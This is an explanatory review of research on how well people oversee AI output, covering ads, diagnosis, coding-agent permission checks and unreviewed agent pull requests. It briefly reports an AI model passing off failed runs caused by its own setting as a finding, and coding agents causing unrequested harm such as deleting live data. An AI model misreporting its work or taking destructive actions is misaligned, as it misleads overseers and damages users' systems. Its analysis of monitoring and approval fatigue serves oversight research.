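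Accounts differ on how the AI-modified ads performed. Kahn wrote that they did worse than the experts' originals. The abstract, reprinted on Compass Lexecon's page *The Impact of Visual Generative AI on Advertising Effectiveness* (2025), has only "no significant improvement". The Decoder's *Telling consumers an ad is AI-generated cuts clicks by 31 percent* reports that they sometimes performed worse. The safest reading is that letting AI alter a finished human design brought no reliable benefit. The researchers argue that the existing design constrained the AI and that people found the results less realistic. When the AI started from scratch, it could choose the composition, color and perspective together, and viewers found the ads easier to take in and more emotionally engaging.

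In the modified ads, a human made the ad and the AI then edited it. As Kahn points out, the researchers didn't test the opposite order, in which AI makes an ad and a human expert edits it. A creative director would normally review AI work in that second order, so the experiment doesn't show whether such a review improves or worsens the AI's work.

The AI-made ads in the experiment did even better when the AI also redesigned the product's packaging. This is a useful finding about creative freedom, and it also suggests what a reviewer might be for. In a real campaign, someone has to notice that the bottle in the ad differs from the one in the shop, which click-through rates don't show, and either change the ad or persuade the client to change the bottle.

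When the researchers disclosed that AI had been involved, click-through fell by as much as 31.5%. (Kahn describes this as a fall in the likelihood of buying, but NYU Stern and The Decoder both say clicks.) According to The Decoder, the comparison was with unlabelled human ads. On those figures, an advertiser who has to label an AI-made ad loses much more than the gain from using AI.

Exner, Hartmann and colleagues, in *AI in disguise*, found something similar without any labels. They analyzed over two million daily records of ads from more than seven thousand advertisers on a display-ad platform. Ads with AI-made images got more clicks than ads with human-made ones, but only if the images didn't look like AI. Advertisers chose whether to use AI, so the better results may partly reflect differences between those who did and those who didn't. If the pattern is real, it could be worth paying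 someone just to reject images that look artificial.

A later experiment suggests that designing the AI system well can achieve some of this too. INFORMS's *AI-Generated Ads Dramatically Outperform Human Designers in Live Campaign* (2026) announced a study in the journal *Marketing Science* in which a carefully designed AI system got higher and more consistent click-through rates than human designers. It also beat an AI model optimized only for looks. An AI that makes attractive pictures doesn't necessarily make effective ads, so "AI-alone output" can mean very different things depending on who set up the system.

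#### Choosing between ads

Work that researchers call AI-made can also include a hidden human contribution. In *LLM-Generated Ads*, Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025) first asked 400 people about one-line ads for an imaginary phone, aimed at particular personality types. GPT-3.5, an older model, wrote half of the ads, and the other half were human-written ads from earlier research. The result was a tie, with people choosing the AI's ads 51.1% of the time and the human ads 48.9%.

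Their second experiment used newer models and complete ads with pictures, and did not match the ads to people's personalities. The 800 participants chose the AI's ad 59.1% of the time. The AI's advantage was largest for ads that appealed to authority (63%) and popularity (62.5%), and almost disappeared for ads that stressed limited stock (51.5%). Each group of 200 people compared a single pair of ads, so the experiment tested very few ads.

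Three models produced candidates for the AI's entries, and one of the researchers, a computer scientist with no training in advertising, selected the best. Meguellati and colleagues regard this as a conservative test, since a professional would presumably have chosen better. They may well be right, but the selection was also a low-effort human check, in which the person chose ads without rewriting them. The study had no group of unselected AI ads, so it is unclear how much of the AI's lead came from the selection.

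#### Teams on X

Ju and Aral tested joint work on a much larger scale. In October 2024 they assigned 2,234 people to make ads for a think tank's annual report, either with another person or with an AI agent built on GPT-4o. Partners could chat and edit the same text and pictures. The agent could do everything a human partner could except submit an ad, so a person had to submit every ad.

People with an AI partner submitted 50% more ads each. They left more of the writing to the AI, so they made 73% fewer direct edits to the text. Independent raters scored their text about 0.3 points higher on a 7-point scale and their images about 0.1 points lower. The researchers then paid to run roughly 2,000 of the ads on the social network X, where they appeared 4.9 million times and drew 7,546 clicks.

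Overall, ads from the two kinds of team did equally well on X. The estimated difference in click-through rate ranges from about 6% worse for the teams with AI to about 4% better, so a large difference is unlikely. Ads with better text got somewhat more clicks, and Ju and Aral argue that the AI's strength in writing and weakness in choosing pictures roughly cancelled out. This suggests having the AI write the copy and people choose the images, at least with the models of 2024. Image models have improved since then.

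Neither an AI nor a person worked alone in this experiment, so it can't show whether the person in the AI team improved the ads. It does show that replacing one of two people with an AI didn't reduce clicks. The ads from teams with AI also resembled one another more closely, which a test of single ads would miss, and the people who handed over the most writing produced the most typical ads. Each of those ads may be good, but a client may still be unhappy with a campaign that looks like everybody else's, and a reviewer who approves the ads one at a time won't notice the similarity.

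Clicks are an incomplete standard because they don't measure an ad's truthfulness, its taste or its effect on the client's reputation. A misleading ad may get more clicks than an honest one, so an ad that a lawyer would have stopped can score well in an experiment that counts clicks.

### Diagnosis

Diagnosis is easier to grade, since each test case has a known answer. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) summarizes a study that Microsoft published in *Science* in October 2026. Microsoft's system MAI-DxO and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, while physicians with reference materials were right 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

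Suppose that the AI gets 80 out of 100 cases right and the doctor, working alone, gets 50, and that they make their mistakes independently. Only the AI would be right in 40 cases, and only the doctor in 10. A pair that always knew which of them to believe would get 90 cases right, 10 more than the AI alone. If the doctor overruled the AI every time they disagreed, the pair would get 50 right.

The doctor can therefore help, but only by telling those 10 cases from the other 40 well enough that their catch rate is more than four times their false correction rate. There may be fewer than 10 cases to find, because a case that is obscure for the doctor is often obscure for the AI too, so their mistakes are probably not independent. The same arithmetic may explain much of what Merali saw. When the AI is only slightly better than the person, the two are about equally likely to be right in most disagreements,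 and sensible corrections easily improve the result. When the AI is far better, a person who gives their own opinion its usual weight will make the result worse.

The order in which doctors and AI give their opinions may also matter. Kahn describes a trial in which doctors either gave a second opinion after seeing ChatGPT's diagnosis, or made their own diagnosis first and had ChatGPT respond. According to Kahn, the doctors did better when ChatGPT went first. The article gives no figures, so readers can't judge whether the difference was large or could have been chance. It would be unwise to design a clinic around this result.

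### An employer's own standard

Most of these experiments tested whether AI could beat people on a set task, but employers often want to know whether the work is good enough to use. The research group Epoch AI tested this with its own work. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that it gave six models 11 tasks of the kind its staff do, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Graders judged the results by the criteria Epoch applies to its employees.

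In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of those criteria on average. A score of 100% would have meant that Epoch could hand the task over. Hong and colleagues stress that 65% doesn't mean the models are two thirds of the way to that point, because the models may have met the easier criteria. Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work if an employee had submitted it.

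Newer models did not change this conclusion. In November, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. The six included the two models at the top of Epoch's own index of benchmark results, so a firm that relied only on benchmark scores could easily have chosen too little review.

One of the October failures shows why a reader of the finished product might miss the problem. GPT-6 Astra had to run a small pilot experiment on other AI models. It set the limit on the length of their answers too low, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about those models' abilities. Such a report could look fine, so a reviewer would have to ask how the experiment worked and know enough to find a 22% failure rate suspicious.

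This seems to conflict with the results for Merali's best models, which scored over 6 out of 7. Much of the difference comes from the standard used to judge the work. Merali's unaided professionals averaged 3.52, about half marks, so an AI could score far higher than they did and still produce work that a demanding employer would send back. The tasks also differed. Merali's AI-alone grades come from short, self-contained assignments, while Epoch's tasks required the models to gather context, use tools and work out from examples what a good result would look like. Hong and colleagues found that the models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, and worse on work that called for judgment.

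The finding that no model passed any task is slightly weaker evidence against AI than it seems. By October, Epoch had removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Removing the tasks that AI has mastered leaves only those it still fails. The test also applies only one employer's standard, and another firm might accept work that Epoch would send back.

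Epoch has partly automated chart-making in its daily work. The firm waits until a particular kind of output regularly meets its own standard before removing the human check, and keeps its people on everything else. This is more cautious than deciding by comparing averages across a whole profession, but it depends on having someone who can still recognize good work.

### Severe errors in small samples

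One system might write reports that score 5 out of 7 every time. Another might score 6 on 99 reports out of 100, but in the hundredth invent a figure that costs the client a fortune, and get a 0 for it. The second system has the higher average, 5.94 against 5, but many clients would be unwise to use it unchecked. Because the scale stops at 0, the grade doesn't show how much worse that report was than a blank page, which would also get a 0.

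Small samples make this worse, because they may not include the bad report at all. Merali's AI-alone grades rest on 109 answers. Even if none had contained a severe error, the true rate could have been as high as 2.7% (at 95% confidence). In the earlier example, where an error did 100 times as much harm as a spoiled output, review was worthwhile until the AI erred only about once in 3,000 outputs, not counting staff time. To be equally confident that an AI had reached that level, researchers would need about 9,000 outputs with no severe errors. None of the experiments on professional work described above graded nearly that many AI-alone outputs.

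Merali also excluded submissions graded zero from the main quality comparisons. That was reasonable, since the lowest grades typically went to people who ignored the instructions or used bots. But an employer worried about rare disasters would want to look at the worst submissions first.

The grades may also be unreliable because an expert who grades a report is doing much the same job as a reviewer. If a fluent report contains a plausible but wrong number, a hurried grader may miss it for the same reasons as a hurried reviewer. Studies of diagnosis largely avoid this problem because the correct answer is known beforehand. Studies of consulting reports don't, so their scores for AI alone may be too high. Scores for people may be too high as well, but probably by less if people's mistakes tend to come with clumsier writing.

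Nobody in these experiments had to answer for the work afterwards. A careless participant in Merali's study stood to lose $30, but a lawyer who signs a brief with invented cases can lose much more. People with that much at stake may check more carefully than the participants did, but they may also make needless changes to show that they checked. A lawyer's signature doesn't change the quality of a brief, so an experiment that measures only quality will miss the signature's value, such as giving the client someone to sue.

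Measuring how often reviewers catch rare errors requires a different kind of experiment. If an AI makes a dangerous mistake once in 3,000 outputs, a reviewer who handles 20 a day would see one about every 150 working days. Waiting that long is impractical, so researchers insert mistakes into the outputs and record whether the reviewer notices them.

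## Experiments that plant errors in front of reviewers

In a planted-error experiment, only the researchers know which items contain errors, so they can count every error that the reviewer misses. They also need to measure how often the reviewer rejects correct items (the false correction rate), because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every error.

A reviewer who misses a planted error might have made the same mistake without the AI, so a miss doesn't prove that the AI misled them. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on AI advice in pathology, describes a stricter measure of automation bias that counts only the cases in which a person had the right answer and gave it up for the AI's wrong one. This measure requires people to answer once before they see the AI's answer, and most experiments skip that step.

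### Approving a coding agent's commands

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask most users for permission before taking a risky step. In August 2026, Anthropic changed the default for individual and team customers to an automated check, which reviews each action before it runs and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of the change, reports a planted-error experiment with 1,053 paid testers whom a research vendor recruited for a coding study.

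The testers worked in an environment built only for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command did not run even if the tester said yes.

Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the dangerous command. The automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests, while the check's block rate stayed flat.

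That decline looks like approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people at different points. Anthropic doesn't say how the vendor chose when to show it. If people who click quickly were more likely to reach 50 requests, part of the drop reflects differences between testers rather than fatigue.

Anthropic also counted how often the testers and the check disagreed, which helps show whether it is worth keeping a person as a second reviewer. The check blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers refused 6 that the check allowed. Requiring both to approve each command would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the check alone. Testers refused about 15% of the commands that the check blocked but only 5% of the 116 that it allowed, so they refused commands least often where a second reviewer would have been most useful.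 They might have done better if each had seen only a few requests.

Anthropic makes the product and had a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions. It also doesn't report how many safe commands the check blocked in the experiment, so readers can't weigh the 89% against the false correction rate. The testers had no stake in the code. A tester could reasonably think that nothing in a practice environment matters and that refusing a command only delays the end of the session. Developers with their own files at risk might read more carefully, although they approve 97% of these requests in real use.

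Even if working developers caught dangerous commands three times as often as the testers, they would catch 41%, less than half the check's rate. The experiment is good evidence that the check catches more than a person clicking through requests, but weaker evidence that either rate would hold at work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Doctors with a failing AI

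In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested people with more relevant training. Their 48 participants classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI. The paper calls all of them physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students and only 11 were experienced doctors.

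The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier tests, but they had edited its recommendations so that it got steadily worse. It was correct on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the researchers also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording, as a further sign that something had broken.

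Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. The AI was always wrong in the last block and there were only two possible answers, so participants were right only when they disagreed with it. They therefore caught 58% of its errors, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

Half of the participants saw the AI's recommendation before they answered. The other half answered first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answers, which is a form of cognitive forcing. Schlicker and colleagues expected this to help, but in the last block those who answered first got 52% right after seeing the recommendation, against 65% for those who saw it before answering. With only 24 people in each group, a gap of that size in one block could be chance, so the trial doesn't establish that answering first does harm, but it gives no sign that it helped.

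Participants' first answers didn't get significantly worse from block to block, which is evidence against fatigue or harder recordings as the cause of their lost accuracy. In the last block, every change toward the AI's answer replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Participants also became less confident in their first answers, even though those answers were as good as before. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led participants to doubt themselves instead of the machine.

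Afterwards, only 6 of the 48 people mentioned unprompted that the AI had been failing. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed. Average trust in the AI fell from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale while its accuracy dropped from 90% to zero.

Schlicker and colleagues propose two standards for successful oversight. A person working with an AI should do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than a person without it. When the AI was good, participants missed the first standard, scoring 81% while the AI alone scored 90%. Once the AI deteriorated, they missed the second standard because they did better than the AI but worse than people working without it.

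In a hospital, doctors could also examine the patient or ask a colleague, which would help them catch errors. But real software would probably fail less dramatically than an AI that is always wrong, and slighter faults are harder to notice. The paper suggests that hospitals and developers watch for such failures across many patients, since a doctor treating one patient at a time has little chance of seeing the pattern.

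### Faulty advice and faulty drafts

A chatbot can explain its diagnosis, and the explanation might expose an error or make it more persuasive. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% did.

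For half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for those who received the original recommendations. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. This difference is averaged over all six cases, including the three with sound advice. If the two groups did equally well on those three, the bad advice lowered scores on the other three by about 28 points on average.

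Everyone in the trial could consult ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether bad advice was worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarizes an earlier simulation in which 223 health professionals were less accurate with incorrect advice than they had been without any.

Doctors can do better when something flags doubtful advice. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial in which 72 doctors with AI training saw six recommendations from a newer model, again with serious errors in three. Some doctors also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and, beside each recommendation, a traffic light based on ratings from three other AI models. They scored 7.6 points higher than doctors who saw the recommendations alone, though the true benefit could plausibly range from 1 to 14 points.

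Draft messages to patients need a different kind of check, because the doctor only has to read and send them. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which 20 primary care doctors reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies, 4 of which contained a serious error. One draft had a typing error in a drug's name, another gave outdated advice on Covid vaccines, and a third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth mistook a child's diabetic emergency for a stomach bug, and only 5 of the 20 doctors flagged it.

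PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that doctors missed the errors in two thirds of the faulty drafts on average. Only one doctor corrected all four, yet 90% said they trusted the drafts. For each error, at least 65% of the doctors missed it and no more than 45% sent the draft unedited, so at least a fifth edited the draft but left the error in. A hospital that counted edits as proof of careful review would have accepted those messages as carefully reviewed.

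Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a study that compared AI replies with real ones across 146,000 conversations. The researchers planted no errors, but they concluded that doctors may spend longer editing an AI draft than they would writing the reply themselves.

Experience only partly protects radiologists from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was correct, both the least and the most experienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced rated 19.8% correctly and the most experienced 45.5%.

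Reviewers did much better in other studies. In a radiography study, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, people answered before they saw the AI's decision, and wrong feedback lowered their accuracy by only 4.8 points (9.6 for students). According to *For the record*, a review of AI-written clinical notes, human checking cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. But a clinician who has just dictated a note probably remembers what it should say, and few reviewers of AI output have that advantage. Omissions may be particularly hard to spot, according to the same review.

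*A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports that cardiologists usually identified an AI's hallucinations (invented details), and that AI and cardiologists together made fewer errors overall. This is encouraging because the errors were the AI's own rather than ones researchers had chosen. But the estimate that 6.5% of responses contained a clinically significant hallucination came from cardiologists' reports, which can't include the hallucinations they missed. Researchers can count missed errors when they have planted the errors themselves.

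### Checking figures against a table

The largest of these experiments, *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), asked 2,784 people on Prolific to check greenhouse-gas figures against tables from company reports. Each person saw ten tables, each with a figure presented as an AI's, and marked the figure correct or incorrect. The researchers had written the wrong figures themselves, imitating the kinds of mistakes that language models make on such tables.

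How often people caught an error depended mostly on what kind it was. They caught 82% of garbled numbers, such as those with two digits confused, and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions. They caught only 31% of errors that broke the rules on what to count, although those rules appeared at the bottom of every screen. People also rejected one correct figure 79% of the time, because it looked wrong to anyone who didn't know that there are two ways to count emissions from purchased electricity.

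Some participants had to supply the right figure whenever they marked one incorrect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) accurately cites the experiment as evidence that people correct fewer errors when correction takes extra effort. But these participants also rejected fewer correct figures, and their overall accuracy was no lower (68%, against 66% for the rest). Whether the extra step does harm therefore depends on whether missing an error is worse than rejecting a correct figure. In many offices, approval takes a click while rejection requires an explanation, so the same bias toward approval is probably common.

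Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age or sex did, and people who were more favorable to AI missed more errors. A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate tenth of participants made no difference, perhaps only because it was too small or seemed too hard to win. People also performed about the same whether the first three figures were all correct or all wrong. Similarly, the programmers tested by Dissanayake and colleagues caught no more silent defects overall after they had seen a visible failure.

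### Why the catch rates differ

| Experiment | Reviewers | Planted error | Time pressure | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, coding agent's commands | 1,053 paid testers | One clearly dangerous command per session | No limit mentioned, but many requests | 13.6% (automated check: 89%) |
| Biro, draft messages to patients | 20 primary care doctors | Wrong or missing advice in 4 of 18 drafts | No limit mentioned | About 33% |
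| Dratsch, mammograms | 27 radiologists | Wrong rating in 12 of 40 images | No limit mentioned | 19.8% to 45.5%, rising with experience |
| Schlicker and colleagues, heart sounds, last block | 48 doctors and final-year students | Wrong answer for all 10 recordings | None, with unlimited replays | 58% |
| Beck and colleagues, emissions figures | 2,784 online workers | Wrong figure in 4 of the last 7 tables | None, at about 50 seconds a table | 82%, 77% or 31%, by type of error |

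The table leaves out the trials of chatbot advice, which scored diagnoses and did not count caught errors.

These rates don't measure quite the same thing. Radiologists had to choose the right rating from several, which is harder than noticing that the AI's rating is wrong. Someone classifying heart sounds could catch half of the errors by guessing, while someone refusing permission requests at random, as rarely as people usually refuse them, would catch far fewer. The 58% for heart sounds is therefore a worse result than it looks next to the 13.6% for commands.

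Errors are easiest to catch when they are visible on the screen. Anyone who compares two numbers can see a misplaced digit. The stomach-bug message contained no wrong word, so the doctor had to think of the missing diagnosis. AI reviewers have a similar weakness. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) planted faults in short programs and found that an AI reviewer caught every textbook bug. For bugs that required knowledge of the program's business, detection ranged from 0% to 100%. In one case the reviewer flagged a harmless assumption and passed the faulty program as correct in all five attempts. Automating the check may therefore not help with the errors that people find hardest to catch.

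Catch rates also tend to be higher in the experiments where more of the items were faulty, as research on rare targets would predict. The experiments differ in too many other ways to show that the higher share of faulty items is the cause. If it is, the medical experiments probably overstate the share of errors that reviewers catch in practice, because few hospitals would keep using an AI that was wrong on 30% of mammograms.

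Reviewers with no stake in the outcome may be less careful than usual, which could bias the results the other way. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine experiments and none in four. In those four, experts did work like their own, while many of the other nine paid online workers for tasks they had no reason to care about. Anthropic's testers resemble those online workers. The doctors in the message experiment missed most of the errors even though the task was familiar, but no patient would have suffered, so they too may have been less careful than usual.

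Time pressure explains less of reviewers' errors than one might expect. None of the experiments in the table compared hurried reviewers with unhurried ones, and *Stuck on Suggestions* describes the wider evidence as mixed, since people relied on automation more under time pressure in some studies and less in others. Participants in the heart-sound trial could replay each recording as often as they liked, but a machine that was wrong every time still led them into errors.

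### Learning a job with AI's help

If knowing the work helps people catch errors, it matters whether people who learn the work with AI still gain that knowledge. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two tasks that required a code library they had never used. Half had an AI assistant that could write the whole answer. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without using AI.

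The programmers who had used AI averaged 50% on the quiz, and those who hadn't averaged 67%, according to the summary by Anthropic, which supported the research. The AI users weren't significantly faster. The gap in scores was widest on debugging questions, which test whether people can find and explain errors in code. Programmers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and fixed them on their own, which probably taught them what such errors look like.

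How people used the assistant seems to have affected their quiz scores. Those who let it write or repair most of their code averaged below 40%, while those who asked it to explain things averaged 65% or more. But these groups had only two to seven members each, and people chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may have been more curious or more able to begin with.

The result is somewhat more credible because it is awkward for a company that sells coding assistants. But the study covered only about half an hour of work with one library, and participants took the quiz immediately afterward. Shen and Tamkin show that people learned less, not that experienced programmers lost skills they already had.

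Other randomized studies have had mixed results. In a reading task with 168 people, *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) found that people who had worked with AI solved 76% of the final problems without it, against 89% for those who never had it. They also skipped more problems, so AI may have reduced their patience, which reviewers need as much as knowledge. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found a similar pattern in logic puzzles. People who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 puzzles a minute without it, against 3.86 for those who had not asked. But participants chose whether to ask, and weaker solvers may have asked more often.

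*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reports the opposite effect. Students who had access to AI while studying scored higher on a later test taken without it. Their advantage was about a quarter of what the other students had learned from the study session. Part of the gain remained a week later. Excluding students who broke the rules on the first test reduced the estimated gain but did not eliminate it.

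Fan (2026) argues in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* that the difference may depend on whether the person or the AI does the thinking. The best evidence is a trial by Bastani and colleagues with about a thousand high-school students. An ordinary chatbot raised their scores on practice problems by 48% but lowered their later exam scores by 17%. A version that gave hints instead of solutions raised practice scores by 127%, with no detectable loss on the exam. The researchers decided which students got which version, so a difference in motivation can't explain the result.

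A law firm or software company could apply this by having juniors attempt the work first and then use AI to criticize it. We don't yet know whether this would make them better reviewers, because these studies tested whether people could do the work themselves. Only Shen and Tamkin's debugging questions came close to testing whether they could find faults in someone else's work. Fan proposes linking records of people's AI use to later tests without AI. If those tests included work with planted errors, they would directly measure how well people who learned in different ways can review.

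## Usage records and surveys: software shipped without human review

Planted errors measure how well people review, but logs from coding tools and from GitHub, the website where many programmers store and discuss shared code, give a better idea of how often anyone reviews at all.

People can check a coding agent's work by approving its actions while it runs, and by reading the finished change, called a *pull request*, before someone merges it into the shared program. Approving actions protects whatever the agent can reach, which may include live systems, while reading the change protects the product. A developer can do one without the other, for instance by letting an agent run all night and reading every line of its code in the morning.

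### Approving actions as the agent works

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) draws on records from Claude Code, which asked for permission by default. New users let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* puts the share at over 40% for users who had completed roughly 750 sessions.

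Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops. Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, in which people step in when something goes wrong instead of approving each step.

That is plausible, but the rise in interruptions is weak evidence of careful watching. Someone who approves every step can stop the agent by refusing, so they have less need to interrupt. Many interruptions also have little to do with errors. According to The Decoder, people gave missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, but in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to carry on alone. People who trust the agent may also be more likely to reach their 750th session, so part of the rise in automatic approval may be due to less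 trusting users having stopped using it.

Most turns are short, with a median of about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Anthropic also found that in software other companies had built on its models, people were involved in some way in 87% of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex, partly because nobody can practically approve each of several hundred steps. Claude made these classifications, and it rated only 0.8% of all actions as irreversible.

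In August, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 97% of individual permission requests but rejected 39% of the plans that the agent presented before starting work. The 97% alone doesn't prove that users are careless, and they evidently exercise judgment when the agent gives them a whole approach to consider. But they may reject a plan only because they prefer another design, so the 39% doesn't show that they would notice a dangerous plan.

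Many users had already removed some permission requests. By June, about half of those who ran Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that let certain commands run without asking. Many of these rules allowed any program in a language such as Python, which Anthropic considers practically the same as allowing everything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all permission requests switched off. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published by Anthropic, attributes this to approval fatigue and describes the automated check as a safer alternative to switching the requests off.

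Anthropic made that check the default on August 14, citing its experiment with paid testers among other evidence, though enterprise customers initially had to opt in. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the tool goes back to asking the user. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar option. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* describes it as handing the final approval to a separate reviewer agent.

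### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared the two kinds of approval in real use. It started with Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, and kept only those from users who had agreed to let it use their data. An AI model then graded each session on how much harm the agent did and how explicitly the user had asked for it. A harm score of 7 out of 10 meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a live database.

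The agent did harm at that level or above that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. The rate was higher with manual approval at every severity level Anthropic tested.

These users chose their own kind of approval, and developers may choose manual approval because they are working on a live system, where a mistake does more damage. Sessions with manual approval would then look worse even if both checks were equally good. Some users in the manual group may also have written broad rules that let most commands through, so "manual approval" could include actions that no person saw.

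Both percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose the safety systems flagged one in 300 sessions with manual approval and one in 100 with the automated check. Serious harm would then occur in about 21 per 100,000 manual sessions and 24 per 100,000 automated ones, which reverses the ranking. Anthropic didn't publish the flagging rates, so readers can't rule this out. The comparison offers some reassurance that the new default didn't cause a disaster among early users, but it can't show that the check reduced harm by more than half. That would take a trial that randomly assigned the type of approval.

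### Merging a change without a second reader

The best-known figure on pull requests comes from *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026), which studied 33,596 pull requests that coding agents made to fairly popular GitHub projects between December 2024 and July 2025. Of these, 61.4% had no recorded review, and most of the rest had only AI reviewers. People reviewed about 16% of the total.

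People reviewed agents' code about as rarely as code written by other people. In projects that had both, a person reviewed 30% of the agents' pull requests and 31% of those by people. The reviewers' comments differed, however. About a quarter of human comments on agents' changes were instructions to an AI tool, such as to fix a failing test, compared with under 2% of those on people's changes.

Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026) found a much larger gap in an overlapping set of projects in *On Autopilot?*. When developers submitted an agent's work under their own names, 79% of the merged changes had no review or comment from anyone else. The share was 19.8% for merged human work and under 2% for merged changes that agents submitted through their own accounts.

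Much of this difference probably comes from how GitHub records authorship. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) explains that GitHub Copilot and another agent, Devin, submit changes through their own accounts, while Codex, Cursor and Claude Code use the account of the developer who launched them. If a developer asks both Copilot and Codex for the same repair, then carefully reads and comments on each result, the developer counts as an outside reviewer of Copilot's change but is officially the author of Codex's, so only the reading of Copilot's change counts as outside review.

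The most useful evidence on change over time is *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Mellon University study of the histories of 2,860 GitHub projects up to February 2026. In mid-2025, over half of merged agent changes had no human review. By February 2026 the share had fallen to about 12%, slightly below the 14% for human changes. The median time to merge an agent change rose from about 20 minutes in May 2025 to 2–3 hours in early 2026.

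These projects seem to have become more careful, though the mix of projects may also have changed. According to Anthropic, the share of GitHub projects with agent activity has more than doubled since late 2025. Later adopters may have been more cautious than early ones. Review also varied with the type of change. Among projects that merged some changes without review, Agarwal and colleagues found that 69% of agents' changes to tests went unreviewed, but only 25% of their bug fixes.

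More review did not usually mean that a second person took part. In the average project, the official author was the only human who took part in reviewing 40.1% of agent changes and 21.5% of human changes. For agent changes, the official author was usually the developer who had launched the agent. Including changes that nobody reviewed, about 75% of agent changes had no second person involved, compared with 52% of human changes.

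| Study | What counts as unreviewed | Agent changes | Human changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duma and colleagues, projects with both kinds, to mid-2025 | No review by a person | 70% | 69% |
| Gao and colleagues, merged under a developer's name, to mid-2025 | No review or comment from another person | 79% | 20% |
| Agarwal and colleagues, merged in February 2026 | No human review, even by the author | About 12% | About 14% |
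| Agarwal and colleagues, merged, average project over the whole period | No review by anyone but the author | 75% | 52% |

The figures in different rows aren't comparable. Even for human changes, the unreviewed share is 69% in one study and 20% in another, partly because Gao and colleagues count any comment as attention. In a smaller and more recent count, Amplifying's *Coding Agents* (2026), 44.3% of 230 agent changes merged in May and June 2026 had no human reviewer other than the author.

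Agarwal and colleagues point out that whether a developer who launched an agent is an independent reviewer is partly a matter of definition. The developer didn't write the code, so they can look at it afresh. But they chose the task and may have approved the plan, so they are unlikely to notice that the change was a bad idea. They also want the work finished. A second programmer would have neither problem, and would learn how that part of the program works.

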